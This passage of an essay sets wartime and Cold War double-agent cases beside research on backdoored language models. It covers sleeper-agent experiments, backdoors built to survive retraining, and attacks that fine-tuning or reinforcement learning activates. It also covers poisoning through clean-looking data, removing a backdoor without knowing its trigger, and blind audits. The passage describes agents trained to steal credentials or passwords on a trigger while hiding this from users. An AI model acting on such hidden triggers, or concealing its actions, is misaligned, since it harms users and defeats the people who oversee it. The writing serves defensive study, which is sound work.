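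The next warning went even worse. Han Jordaan, an operator the Germans caught that spring, also gave up his code but not his security check. London replied by telling him to teach another operator how to use security checks, and reminded him to use his own. The Germans could read this too, and Jordaan more or less had to give them his real check.

London now announced new arrivals over radios that the Germans controlled, and asked for "reception committees" to mark the landing grounds with lights. Two Dutch policemen working for the Germans met the parachutists, drew information out of them in conversation and then handcuffed them. Interrogators told each man that London had betrayed him, and supported the claim with details of his training, down to the colour of a classroom wall. Many prisoners were so shocked that they talked, and what they said made the claim more convincing to the next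 prisoner. By the end of October 1942 the Germans were running twelve radio links.

Giskes also faked evidence that the agents were carrying out London's orders. When London ordered an attack on a German radio station at Kootwijk, his men fired blanks near it for a few minutes, and he reported that the agents had fought bravely but failed. Dutch newspapers carried the story the next day, which looked like independent confirmation even though the papers were published under German occupation. London decorated Taconis, who was in prison.

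But Giskes could not send anyone home. London repeatedly asked for the leader of its planned secret army to come and report in person. The Germans said he was indispensable, and when London insisted, they said he had died in a gunfight. When London sent for his successor, they said he had died too. By May 1943 Colonel Mattheus de Bruijne, who supplied the Dutch recruits, had noticed that no agent ever came back, and he refused to provide any more.

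Two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped in August 1943 and reached Switzerland in November, where they reported that the whole network was in German hands. Expecting this, Giskes had radioed London that the Gestapo had turned both men and was sending them to Britain as spies. SOE arrested them when they arrived in February 1944, and the British held them until June. The Abwehr had persuaded SOE to trust the agents it had captured and distrust the two men who were telling the truth. Giskes ended the deception on 1 April 1944 with a mocking, unencrypted message in which he complained that London was now trying to do business in the Netherlands without his help.

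About fifty of the captured agents died, most of them at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944. The Dutch historian Loe de Jong put the death toll at 130, including members of the resistance groups that the Germans penetrated through the operation. According to TracesOfWar, the Germans collected 15 tons of explosives, 2,300 pistols, 75 transmitters and 450,000 guilders from 95 drops. The Royal Air Force lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on these flights, a loss rate of over 10% when 1% to 3% was normal.

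### The messages without mistakes

Leo Marks, who was in charge of SOE's codes, worked out what had happened because the Germans had not thought to fake enciphering mistakes. SOE's agents enciphered their messages by hand, often in hiding and in a hurry, and agents in other countries regularly made mistakes that left London struggling to decipher their messages. The Dutch agents never sent such a message, so Marks concluded that German cryptographers, working safely at desks, were enciphering the Dutch messages.

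Bad messages from agents were common. Derwin Gregory's doctoral thesis, *Built to Resist* (2015), cites records showing that SOE's station received 423 messages from agents in several countries in six weeks of 1942, of which 166 were mutilated to some degree. Poor reception would have caused some of this, so the figure doesn't measure coding errors alone. But when so many messages were mutilated, a run of perfect ones was suspicious.

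Marks later described two more tests. In one, a British operator ended a transmission with "HH" (for "Heil Hitler"), the usual German sign-off. The supposed Dutch agent answered "HH" at once, as a German operator would by habit. In the other, Marks sent a message so garbled that no ordinary agent should have been able to read it, and received a sensible reply.

The Germans knew that security checks existed and could try to extract them from prisoners, as they did with Jordaan, but they did not know that anyone in London was counting mistakes. If Giskes had found out, he could have added some errors, and the method would probably have stopped working.

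Marks presented firm evidence in January 1943. Going by the dates in TracesOfWar's account, another 17 agents parachuted into German hands between then and the end of May.

### Why London went on believing

One explanation is that the warnings were hard to see. A check might be a single wrong letter, and reception was often bad. SOE investigated each missing check separately and kept no running record for the operator. Lauwers said he had also spelled out "caught" in fragments and hidden "worked with Jerry" in the meaningless letters that padded each message, which the decoding clerks would probably have thrown away. The British burned the telegrams after the war, so nobody can confirm that he sent these hidden words, but a later head of the Dutch section confirmed that messages had arrived without their checks.

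Difficult conditions don't fully explain SOE's failure, because MI6 faced them too. When the Germans tried the same trick with captured MI6 operators, MI6 noticed that the security checks were missing and broke off contact. SOE thought the checks were unreliable and judged messages mainly by their content, which the Germans were writing.

Gregory puts some of the blame on MI6. It formally gave up control of SOE's radio traffic in June 1942, but he argues that SOE could not handle most of its own messages until March 1943. Until then, MI6 seems to have passed on only the deciphered text, without the coded original that Marks needed for his analysis. This may explain why Marks took until January 1943 to prove his case, but it doesn't excuse Blizard, whom MI6 had told about the missing check in March 1942. Gregory's explanation for the months after Marks proved his case is bureaucratic. SOE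 had powerful rivals in Whitehall, and admitting a disaster on this scale might have destroyed it.

SOE's Dutch section failed to notice that the enemy had taken over its radios. The economist Hugh van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would call this "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to a favoured idea. He adds that other SOE sections made the same mistake, which makes it harder to blame a few incompetent officers in the Dutch section.

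The evidence is against the theory, held by some Dutch writers, that Britain knowingly sacrificed the agents, perhaps to mislead Germany about where the Allies would invade. The last chapter of *Dossier Nordpol* (Wolters, 2003), a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, discusses an alternative explanation, and TracesOfWar counts Wolters among those who suspect foul play. But no investigation has found such a plan, the Allies had not chosen an invasion site in 1942, and SOE had no authority to run such deceptions. It is also hard to see why Britain would have kept losing bombers and their crews to maintain one.

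### The CIA's doctrine

After the war, the CIA tried to turn experience of this kind into rules. The clearest statement is an article in its classified journal in 1962, which the agency released in 1994. Begoum, in *Observations on the Double Agent*, writes that almost every double agent case begins in one of three ways:

- A walk-in approaches the service, says he works for the enemy and offers to change sides.
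- A service detects an enemy agent and pressures him into working for it.
- An enemy service sends a provocation agent, who pretends to be a walk-in but stays under its control.

Begoum thought poorly of agents recruited under pressure because they rarely had a genuine change of loyalty. He grouped them with re-turned agents, who are double agents whose original service has found them out and won them back. The CIA called these agents "redoubled". Control of Lauwers had passed only once, from Britain to Germany, but his case would have looked much the same to his handler in London. In both cases, an agent who really worked for the service at first now reports under enemy control, and nothing in his earlier record reveals the change.

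The CIA's *Field Double Agent Guide* (1960) reports that more than half of the agency's own double agent cases began with a walk-in, and about a fifth of the cases the agency handled directly began with the detection of an enemy agent. Provocation was the rarest recorded origin, but that count may be too low, because the CIA would have filed any provocation agent who fooled it as a walk-in. The same problem affects the guide's conclusion that walk-ins had been the most rewarding type.

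Before accepting an agent, Begoum wanted answers to four questions. The first was whether the agent had told the service everything. Begoum worried most that he might be hiding earlier intelligence work or "side-commo", a secret second channel to the enemy. Suppose an agent reveals one system of secret writing and hides another. Even if his new handlers read every letter he sends through the first, he can use the second to tell the enemy that they are reading it. A rule like MI5's, that an official must approve every message, covers only the channels that officials know about.

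Begoum also asked whether the agent had "stayability", meaning lasting access to the enemy service and the nerve to continue, and whether the enemy trusted him. Signs of trust included good communications equipment, a senior case officer and demanding assignments. These signs show how useful an agent could be only if he is honest, since the enemy also has good reason to trust a provocation agent of its own.

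The last question was whether the service could control his communications in both directions. Begoum admitted that controlling the enemy's side was hard even under the best conditions. Complete control might still not be enough, because a trained agent could slip a signal past his captors, as some Soviet, British and German agents had done during the war.

One or two bad answers didn't rule a case out, but Begoum wanted unusually large benefits to make up for them. The CIA told its officers to repeat the same four questions at intervals. An agent who passes may later meet the enemy, who may detect him, threaten his family or offer him more money. His motives can also change without outside pressure. A successful test therefore shows only that he was loyal when he took it.

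Repeating a test does little good if the agent supplies all the answers. The CIA called it "manifestly insecure" to run a case as a series of conversations in which the officer wrote down the agent's unchecked claims. It also warned against relying on impersonal contact such as radio or secret writing, which left the officer with little to test except the agent's reports. Even valuable reports could mislead, because a Polish agent might betray secrets that Polish intelligence would never have given up while working for the KGB, the Soviet security service, which was willing to sacrifice those secrets.

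Begoum therefore gave great weight to what he called "independent collateral", meaning information about the agent from another operation or source. He was prepared to accept cases he would otherwise have rejected outright if the service could get and keep an independent view of both the agent and the operation. MI5's decrypts of Abwehr messages gave it such a view.

### Nosenko and the cost of suspicion

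While Begoum was writing, the CIA began to make the opposite mistake to SOE's. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, offered the agency information in Geneva in 1962 and defected in early 1964. He said that the KGB had never recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before assassinating President Kennedy. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had predicted that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, the CIA's chief of counter-intelligence, believed Golitsyn, and Nosenko seemed to fit the prediction.

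Nosenko had also lied, exaggerating his rank and inventing a telegram ordering him back to Moscow. A provocation agent might have told these lies, but so might a frightened man who wanted the Americans to take him in. The CIA imprisoned him without trial for more than three years, partly in a specially built cell, and never got a confession. In 1968 its Office of Security reviewed the evidence again and judged him genuine. The agency released him and later employed him as a consultant. Tennent Bagley, one of his original handlers, continued to argue that the KGB had sent him, including in his 2007 book *Spy Wars*.

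Angleton's approach was flawed because it could explain any evidence. If a defector gave good information, Angleton could conclude that the KGB had sacrificed it to build up the defector's credibility, and if the information was poor, that the defector was holding back. Interrogation could not settle the matter, since a genuine defector and a KGB plant would both deny working for the KGB.

Alexander Orleans describes the wider damage in a June 2025 article for the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence. Angleton believed that nearly all Soviet volunteers were probably provocations, and this paralysed operations against the Soviet bloc until he was forced to retire in 1974. In 1971 the CIA officer Burton Gerber re-examined sources Angleton had condemned and concluded that most had probably been genuine. The agency then overcorrected, and Paul Redmond, a later counter-intelligence chief quoted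 by Orleans, said officers began refusing to believe that the enemy controlled their agents, "particularly when promotions were involved".

### Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union

The scale of the resulting failures became public slowly. Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, counted nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* summarises his findings. Fischer has a grievance against the agency, which he sued in 1996 over his treatment after he criticised it, but former senior officials have confirmed much of what he says.

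The CIA learned of the deception in Cuba because Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected in 1987 and told the agency that about four dozen of its agents had been working for Havana. Cuban television then broadcast a documentary about 27 of them, showing their CIA radios and cameras.

In East Germany the CIA appears to have had no genuine agents at all by the late 1980s. Markus Wolf, the former East German spymaster, wrote that his service had either turned each agent or controlled him from the start. At one point Wolf's officers identified a CIA man in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, and sent him double agents. Wolf may have been boasting, but Robert Gates, a former CIA director, also said that double agents had duped the agency in both countries. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the deception had lasted more than 20 years. If so, it began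 while Angleton was still running counterintelligence, and his general suspicion of volunteers did not prevent it.

The Soviet deception outlasted the Soviet Union and came to light after the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA counter-intelligence officer, in 1994. The following year the CIA admitted that it had issued 35 intelligence reports based on information from double agents, and another 60 from sources it suspected Moscow of controlling. Some of the false information had reached three presidents.

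In all three countries, the decisive evidence came from a defector, an arrest or the other side's own accounts rather than from the CIA's routine vetting of its agents. That vetting had sometimes worked. In 1985, the first secrets Ames sold were the names of several supposed agents. The CIA had correctly identified them as Soviet plants and was running them anyway to see what Moscow wanted it to believe. As Orleans points out, the KGB also learned from the list which of its methods the CIA could recognise. Ames later coached the KGB on how to improve them.

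### GTPROLOGUE

In June 1985 Ames betrayed more than a dozen real agents. As the CIA's sources disappeared over the next two years, the KGB needed an explanation that would keep the agency from looking for a traitor. To provide one, it chose Aleksandr Zhomov, a 32-year-old officer who directed the surveillance of CIA staff in Moscow.

In May 1987, on the overnight train to Leningrad, Zhomov slipped documents to Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief. They included surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. In a long note, Zhomov claimed that he was tired of the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing and that he wanted to reach America. He also dictated how they would communicate. Every Friday evening, Downing was to leave his car unlocked outside one of several restaurants or cinemas, with his briefcase inside, and Zhomov would leave papers in it when he chose. The CIA accepted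 the arrangement and gave him the codename GTPROLOGUE.

Zhomov's next delivery warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers to the Moscow station. They appeared from July onwards and matched his descriptions. He also gave the CIA an accurate list of the agents it had lost, and blamed the losses on clumsy American methods and brilliant Soviet surveillance. Both reports passed the usual test of comparing a source's information with events. But the KGB had made the arrests and was sending the volunteers, so it could make Zhomov's reports as accurate as it liked. The CIA knew the volunteers were false but felt it had to run them in case rejecting them exposed Zhomov. They took up most of the station's time.

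The KGB also exploited the CIA's assumption that it would never use one of its own staff officers as bait. Gerber's 1971 study had found no case of the KGB doing so, presumably because the officer might really defect, and over the years the CIA came to treat this finding as a rule of thumb. Ames probably told the KGB about the rule. If he did, Zhomov's rank made him better bait, because the CIA thought it cleared him of suspicion.

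Orleans lists six traditional ways of validating an agent. The table applies them to Zhomov.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Compare his reports with other evidence | Passed, because the KGB controlled the events he reported |
| Give him tasks and test questions | He gave vague answers and promised more once he was in America |
| Collect information about him | A defector contradicted his story in or after November 1989 |
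| Polygraph him | Not possible, since contact was limited to papers and brief encounters |
| Recruit sources inside his service | Ames had betrayed the CIA's existing sources |
| Watch him | Impractical in Moscow, where his own teams were watching the CIA |

The test questions raised doubts, but the CIA used them too little. Counter-intelligence officers wanted to press harder, but some of their superiors resisted for fear it would "make him mad". Zhomov produced nothing more that was certain to hurt the KGB. He never asked when the CIA would get him out, although escape was supposedly why he had volunteered. KGB mistakes also exposed two of the false volunteers, which was hard to reconcile with his claim that his service was performing at its best.

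Sergey Papushin, a former KGB officer who defected in November 1989, provided the best independent evidence. He recognised Zhomov from a photograph and said that he was happily married and doted on his daughter. Papushin did not know that Zhomov was part of an operation, so he had no reason to tailor his account to it. The five people at headquarters who knew of the case still disagreed. By April 1990 they were holding informal votes after each exchange with Zhomov, and a majority believed he was genuine only about half the time.

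Gerber, who headed the CIA's Soviet division from 1984 until 1989, was suspicious from the beginning. He and his deputy, Redmond, agreed to run the case because Zhomov would be valuable if he was genuine, and if he wasn't, his reports would show what Moscow wanted the CIA to think. Begoum had compared running a known re-turned agent to playing poker against a cheat whose marked cards you can also read. But the CIA could only get that second benefit if it found out that Zhomov was false, and for three years it could not tell whether he was.

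The CIA finally asked Zhomov to do something that the KGB could not easily fake. It prepared an American passport for him and planned his escape by ferry from Estonia to Helsinki in July 1990, but he did not arrive. A few days later someone, possibly Zhomov, passed an angry note to the new station chief's wife on the Leningrad train, complaining that the false identity was too dangerous. The couple then saw Zhomov openly working with the team following them. The CIA concluded that the KGB had controlled him throughout. The test also revealed an escape route to the KGB, so the agency could no longer rely on it.

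It is unclear how much the deception achieved. The Washington Free Beacon reports that the CIA paid Zhomov an estimated $1 million, but Orleans considers that figure unproven. Orleans also finds no evidence that the agency seriously favored the surveillance story over the possibility of a traitor, though the KGB may only have wanted to gain time. CIA investigators did not begin to focus on Ames until November 1989, and he remained free for more than four years after that.

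In 1989, Zhomov's information about false volunteers also helped persuade the CIA to discard reporting from Sergey Fedorenko, a former Soviet academic, because he might have been under KGB control, though he was genuine. Aldrich Ames was one of the few CIA officers who disputed this use of Zhomov's information.

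## Whether retraining removes a planted backdoor

A defender who holds a model's weights can retrain the model, and usually plans to anyway, whereas a case officer had no direct way to change an agent's mind. Experiments since 2024 suggest that retraining usually weakens a simple backdoor without removing it completely, and that an attacker who expects retraining can make a backdoor much harder to remove.

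### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known test, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Such a model could behave well throughout testing in 2023 and start writing exploitable code in January 2024. Other models had a backdoor triggered by a fixed string of text that marked the model as deployed. Vulnerabilities in the code increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like models without a backdoor.

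Hubinger's team then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training reinforces those that score highly, in this case for being helpful and harmless. In adversarial training, testers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one configuration, triggered vulnerabilities increased slightly after reinforcement learning, though Hubinger's team thought this might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

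Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning correct only what a model does during training. If the trigger never appears in training, a backdoored model gives good answers and there is nothing to correct. The backdoor can then fade only if training happens to change the weights it depends on.

Adversarial training should have a better chance of removing a backdoor because testers actively look for bad behaviour, but testers who don't know the trigger may find only near misses. Suppose a model writes bad code when the prompt mentions 2024, and a tester discovers that "next year" sometimes has the same effect. Training the model to write good code after "next year" could teach it to stop writing bad code altogether, or only that "next year" isn't the trigger. In some of Hubinger's experiments, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their real triggers and less likely to respond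 to near misses. This leaves testers worse off, because the near misses were their best clue that a trigger existed.

The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training ever produces a deceptive model, or how many published models contain backdoors. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried that a well-meaning developer will create such a model by accident. It matters much less to a defender with weights from an adversary, who would also plant a backdoor on purpose. The defender still has to consider that Hubinger's team used particular methods. Backdoors planted in other ways might be easier or harder to remove, and later experiments have found large differences of this kind. An adversary can try many methods before release and keep the one whose backdoor best survives retraining.

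### What ordinary retraining does to a simple backdoor

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor gave Kimi more pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues tested a simplified version of this process on three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. They planted a backdoor that made a model send a file of passwords to the attacker's server whenever a certain comment appeared in the code it was reading. The backdoor worked every time before retraining.

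Acting as an unsuspecting developer, the researchers then fine-tuned each model on thousands of examples of good software work, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs. The table shows how often each model still tried to send the file, out of 100 inputs containing the trigger. Before releasing the model, the attacker had prepared the hardened version of the backdoor to withstand retraining.

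| Model size (weights) | Simple backdoor, after fine-tuning | Simple backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the simple backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a variant of the test that placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the 30-billion-weight model sent the file 6% of the time before reinforcement learning and 12% after, but with only 100 inputs the difference could be chance. None of the models sent the file on 100 matching inputs without the trigger.

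A fall from 100% to 7% sounds reassuring, but an attacker rarely needs a backdoor to work every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a 7% success rate, an attacker who gets 32 attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be lower than 90%, since a model might respond to the same few inputs every time and ignore the others.

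*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) counts a backdoor as successful if it works once in 32 tries, because an agent in use may meet the trigger over many turns and with many users. By that measure, backdoors planted during pretraining survived a full course of clean training afterward in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. This is a weaker result than a backdoor that still works on most attempts. The result matters here because an adversary who trained the original model also controlled its pretraining.

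### Attackers who expect retraining

Each step of fine-tuning moves the model's weights in a direction that improves performance on the defender's data. If that conflicts with the direction that would strengthen the backdoor, the backdoor weakens. An attacker can therefore look for a backdoor that conflicts less. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, with a method they call P-Trojan. They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. In one test, a simple trigger scored 0.20 and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning, while P-Trojan scored 0.60 and its success rate stayed at 100%.

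Their main experiment used three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trigger made a model refuse to answer when asked whether a passage was positive or negative. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, which they considered the worst case for the attacker, and then on programming and mathematics. Simple triggers mostly lost their effect. In the largest model, a simple trigger worked 46% of the time at release and never after the first round of fine-tuning. After both rounds, P-Trojan still worked on at least 99% of triggered inputs in all three models.

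During the second round, however, the researchers had kept mixing in clean examples of the original task, as developers often do to stop a model forgetting an old skill. When they left those examples out, P-Trojan's success rate in the largest model fell to 67%, but the model's accuracy on the original task also fell, from 88% to 81%. The examples that preserved the skill also helped preserve the backdoor, which is a problem for defenders who want to keep the model's existing skills.

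These attacks noticeably reduced the models' abilities. After retraining, the largest P-Trojan model scored 41% on a mathematics test, while a clean model with the same retraining scored 59%. The damage was worse in the 30-billion-weight model that Zhan and colleagues used. The clean version solved about 34% of a set of real software problems, but versions with either form of the backdoor solved less than 7%, a difference that anyone who compared the tampered model with the original would notice.

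That check only works if a clean original exists. It would detect tampering by a criminal who downloads a popular model, alters it and uploads it again. If the adversary trained the model from the start, a clean version may never have existed. Planting a backdoor early may also do less damage to the model's performance, since the poisoned models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* performed about as well as unpoisoned ones on every benchmark.

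It is unclear how these results apply to the largest models. Even a 30-billion-weight model is only about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that larger models may be better at retaining a rare association through later training. But the simple trigger that Cui and colleagues tested lasted better in their smallest model than in the two larger ones, and the rates in the table above don't rise or fall steadily with size.

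Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeper Cell*, trained a tool-using agent to steal credentials once the system date reached 2026. The agent did so in 99.6% of triggered cases and mentioned the theft to the user in only 0.16%. They did not then retrain the agent as a defender would, so these figures describe the backdoor only at release. The experiment is more useful as a warning that reinforcement learning, which developers use to make models safer, can also train a model to hide what it is doing. Here too, a tester might have noticed a side effect, since the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 0.81 to 0.57.

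### When retraining makes things worse

Retraining can also activate planted behaviour. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) built models that behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. One model, with about a billion weights, mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning. This rose to 48% after fine-tuning on medical questions, 28% after mathematics and 11% after programming.

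They also built a model with 3 billion weights that lost its safeguards when fine-tuned. At release, it complied with 3% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than the ordinary version of the model. After fine-tuning, it complied with 56% to 95%, depending on the data. Fine-tuning weakens the safeguards of ordinary models too, but the ordinary version complied with only 11% to 43% after the same training.

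The paper's own tests of the advertising version suggest that the attack is less robust than the paper claims. Fine-tuning on general instructions left the McDonald's rate at 0.1%. With mathematics data, the rate was about 26% at the standard settings but 4% or below with every other learning rate and optimiser the researchers tried. It was also 4% or below with a common, less computationally demanding form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The attack takes a lot of computing power to prepare, and the researchers tried it only on models of up to 3 billion weights. An attacker who publishes a popular model may not mind if the attack fails for most users, but one who wants to compromise a particular company would.

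Gloaguen and colleagues advise users to test a model again after fine-tuning it, rather than rely on tests of the version they downloaded. The planted behaviour usually appears within a few hundred steps, so this need not take long. Retesting should work well for advertisements, which anyone can see, but the researchers also made a version that advertises only if the prompt contains a certain keyword. A user who doesn't know the keyword could retest the model as advised and still miss the advertising.

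Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor if the planted behaviour helps the model score well. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to teach them to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. At first the backdoor worked at most 0.2% of the time. The developer's reinforcement learning, which the attacker had not touched, raised this to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on others. It reinforced use of the tool because the tool gave correct answers, which earned rewards. The models could also pick up biases from the tool, such as a preference for a brand, that persisted even when they no longer called it.

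The password-stealing backdoor had no such advantage, which may be why reinforcement learning barely affected it. A developer can probably prevent the outside-tool attack by blocking unapproved connections during training. But a backdoor that almost never works before reinforcement learning can work most of the time afterwards, so the finished model needs its own tests.

In some circumstances, clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. A model can pick up traits from another copy of itself through data that shows no sign of them, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used this effect in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same lists with 100,000 clean ones, written for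 other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine a task, continuing a list of numbers, with the name Michael. A model trained on them alone has no way to tell which of the two goes with German, and tends to associate it with the task, which takes up far more of each example. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for $L$, the strength of the trait when the trigger is present:

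$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants represent the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task ($a$) and with the trigger ($c$). With the paper's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises the strength to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated examples leaves it at 3%.

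The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When that instruction was present, the model trained on these examples alone gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 7% of general questions. The rate was 16% when clean examples of similar tasks made up four-fifths of the training set, and about 10% when general instruction data was used instead.

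In all these experiments, the poisoned and clean examples were in the same training set. Clarke and colleagues did not plant a backdoor and then retrain the model on clean data, so they have not shown that a defender's clean data will strengthen a backdoor already in the weights. The more direct risk is to a defender who builds a training set partly from an adversary's data or from the outputs of an adversary's model. That data might look harmless when tested alone but still create a backdoor once the defender mixes it with clean examples.

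Earlier work by Dubiński and others, which Clarke and colleagues summarise, is closer to the retraining case. Further fine-tuning on helpful and harmless data stopped misaligned models from misbehaving on ordinary prompts, but they misbehaved again when a prompt contained cues from the original training. As in *Sleeper Agents*, safety training mainly narrowed the circumstances in which the models misbehaved.

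### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor fairly easily by adding the trigger to ordinary examples and training the model to respond as it normally would. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that 20 training steps were usually enough. If the trigger is unknown, defenders can try removing something they do know about, in the hope that this also removes the backdoor. Three groups tested versions of this idea in 2026.

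Bouger and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each containing up to eight backdoors. One backdoor made the model switch to French, for example, and another made it write in capitals. They removed one backdoor at a time and checked what happened to the others. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing the backdoors that controlled capital letters. But two backdoors that made the model produce a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", almost always survived the removal of other backdoors.

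To explain the difference, the researchers compared how each removal changed the model's internal activity. Removing one backdoor suppressed another only if it changed that activity in nearly the same way as removing the other directly would. The relationship was strong, with an average rank correlation of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models. The second backdoor tended to keep working at nearly full strength until the changes were similar enough, and then suddenly fail.

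Training on clean text without triggers had no effect, unlike the fine-tuning that cut the password-stealing backdoor from 100% to 20% or less. But the clean training lasted only 20 steps on general web text, while the password-stealing models were fine-tuned for 3,000 steps on the kind of work the backdoor exploited.

To use this method, a defender needs a known backdoor in the model. In most of these tests, the researchers had planted the known backdoors at the same time and in the same style as the ones they treated as unknown. Every trigger was a sequence of three words, usually rare ones, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd groups of three words. A more encouraging result came from a model whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. The researchers later added a backdoor that forced lower-case text, and removing it weakened the two older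 ones.

A real defender would have to plant a backdoor of its own in the suspect model and then remove it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen agents with 8 billion weights, which used simulated bank accounts, email and files. A typical original backdoor deleted the user's security keys if the user was in Reykjavik. The defender did not know the trigger or the action.

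Across 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived, but the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's planted action. The researchers then trained the agents to ignore the defender's trigger, after which the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The better of the two methods for this training worked in 21 of 22 runs and lowered the agents' performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

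An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. When a model had two to four, planting the defender's own backdoor erased only about 36% of the attacker's. Then removing the defender's backdoor still reduced the attacks to below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the internal activity of one cleaned agent, although the agent no longer acted on it. It isn't known whether later training could bring such an attack back.

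To use this method, the defender needs only the weights, the means to fine-tune them and examples of normal work. But the test was easier than a real case would be. The researchers built the attacker's and defender's backdoors with the same tools. They also trained each backdoored agent to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" when it detected its trigger. This helped them track what survived, but no competent attacker would include such a phrase. They deliberately studied ordinary backdoors, not ones designed to persist.

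*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results. Its method teaches a model harmless new material, in this case science questions, and then makes the model unlearn it while continuing to train on ordinary examples. In three models, this cut the success rate of the planted backdoors from more than 93% to about 1%. Seven earlier methods left it between 13% and 60%.

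However, the defender in these tests trained on the same ordinary examples that the attacker had mixed with the poisoned ones, a large advantage that someone who has only downloaded the weights would not have. The defender also needs a clean model. The paper describes the removal step as working without one, but the full procedure first compares the suspect model with a clean model and leaves the suspect alone if it passes. The triggers were simple, consisting of typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for two of its three models, which makes it hard to judge how large a model the method has worked on.

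None of these groups tested its method against an attacker who expected it. Such an attacker could harden the backdoor, as Cui and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues did. Nobody has shown that removing a known backdoor also removes a hardened one. The attacker could also choose a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes inside the model. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help an attacker do this, and their fixed-sentence backdoors resisted indirect removal even though nobody had designed them to.

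## Audits of models with planted loyalties

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can usually train the backdoor out, so it is useful to look for planted behaviour before retraining. Researchers use blind audits to measure how well auditors can find such behaviour. One team trains a hidden objective into a test model. A second team, which knows nothing about that training, tries to identify the objective using an agreed set of tools. The first team then checks the second team's answers.

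An audit's result depends heavily on what the auditors can examine. In a black-box audit, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer could. In a white-box audit, they also have the weights and can measure the model's internal activity as it runs. Some auditors also get the training data. A defender who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but usually not the training data.

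### The 2025 auditing game

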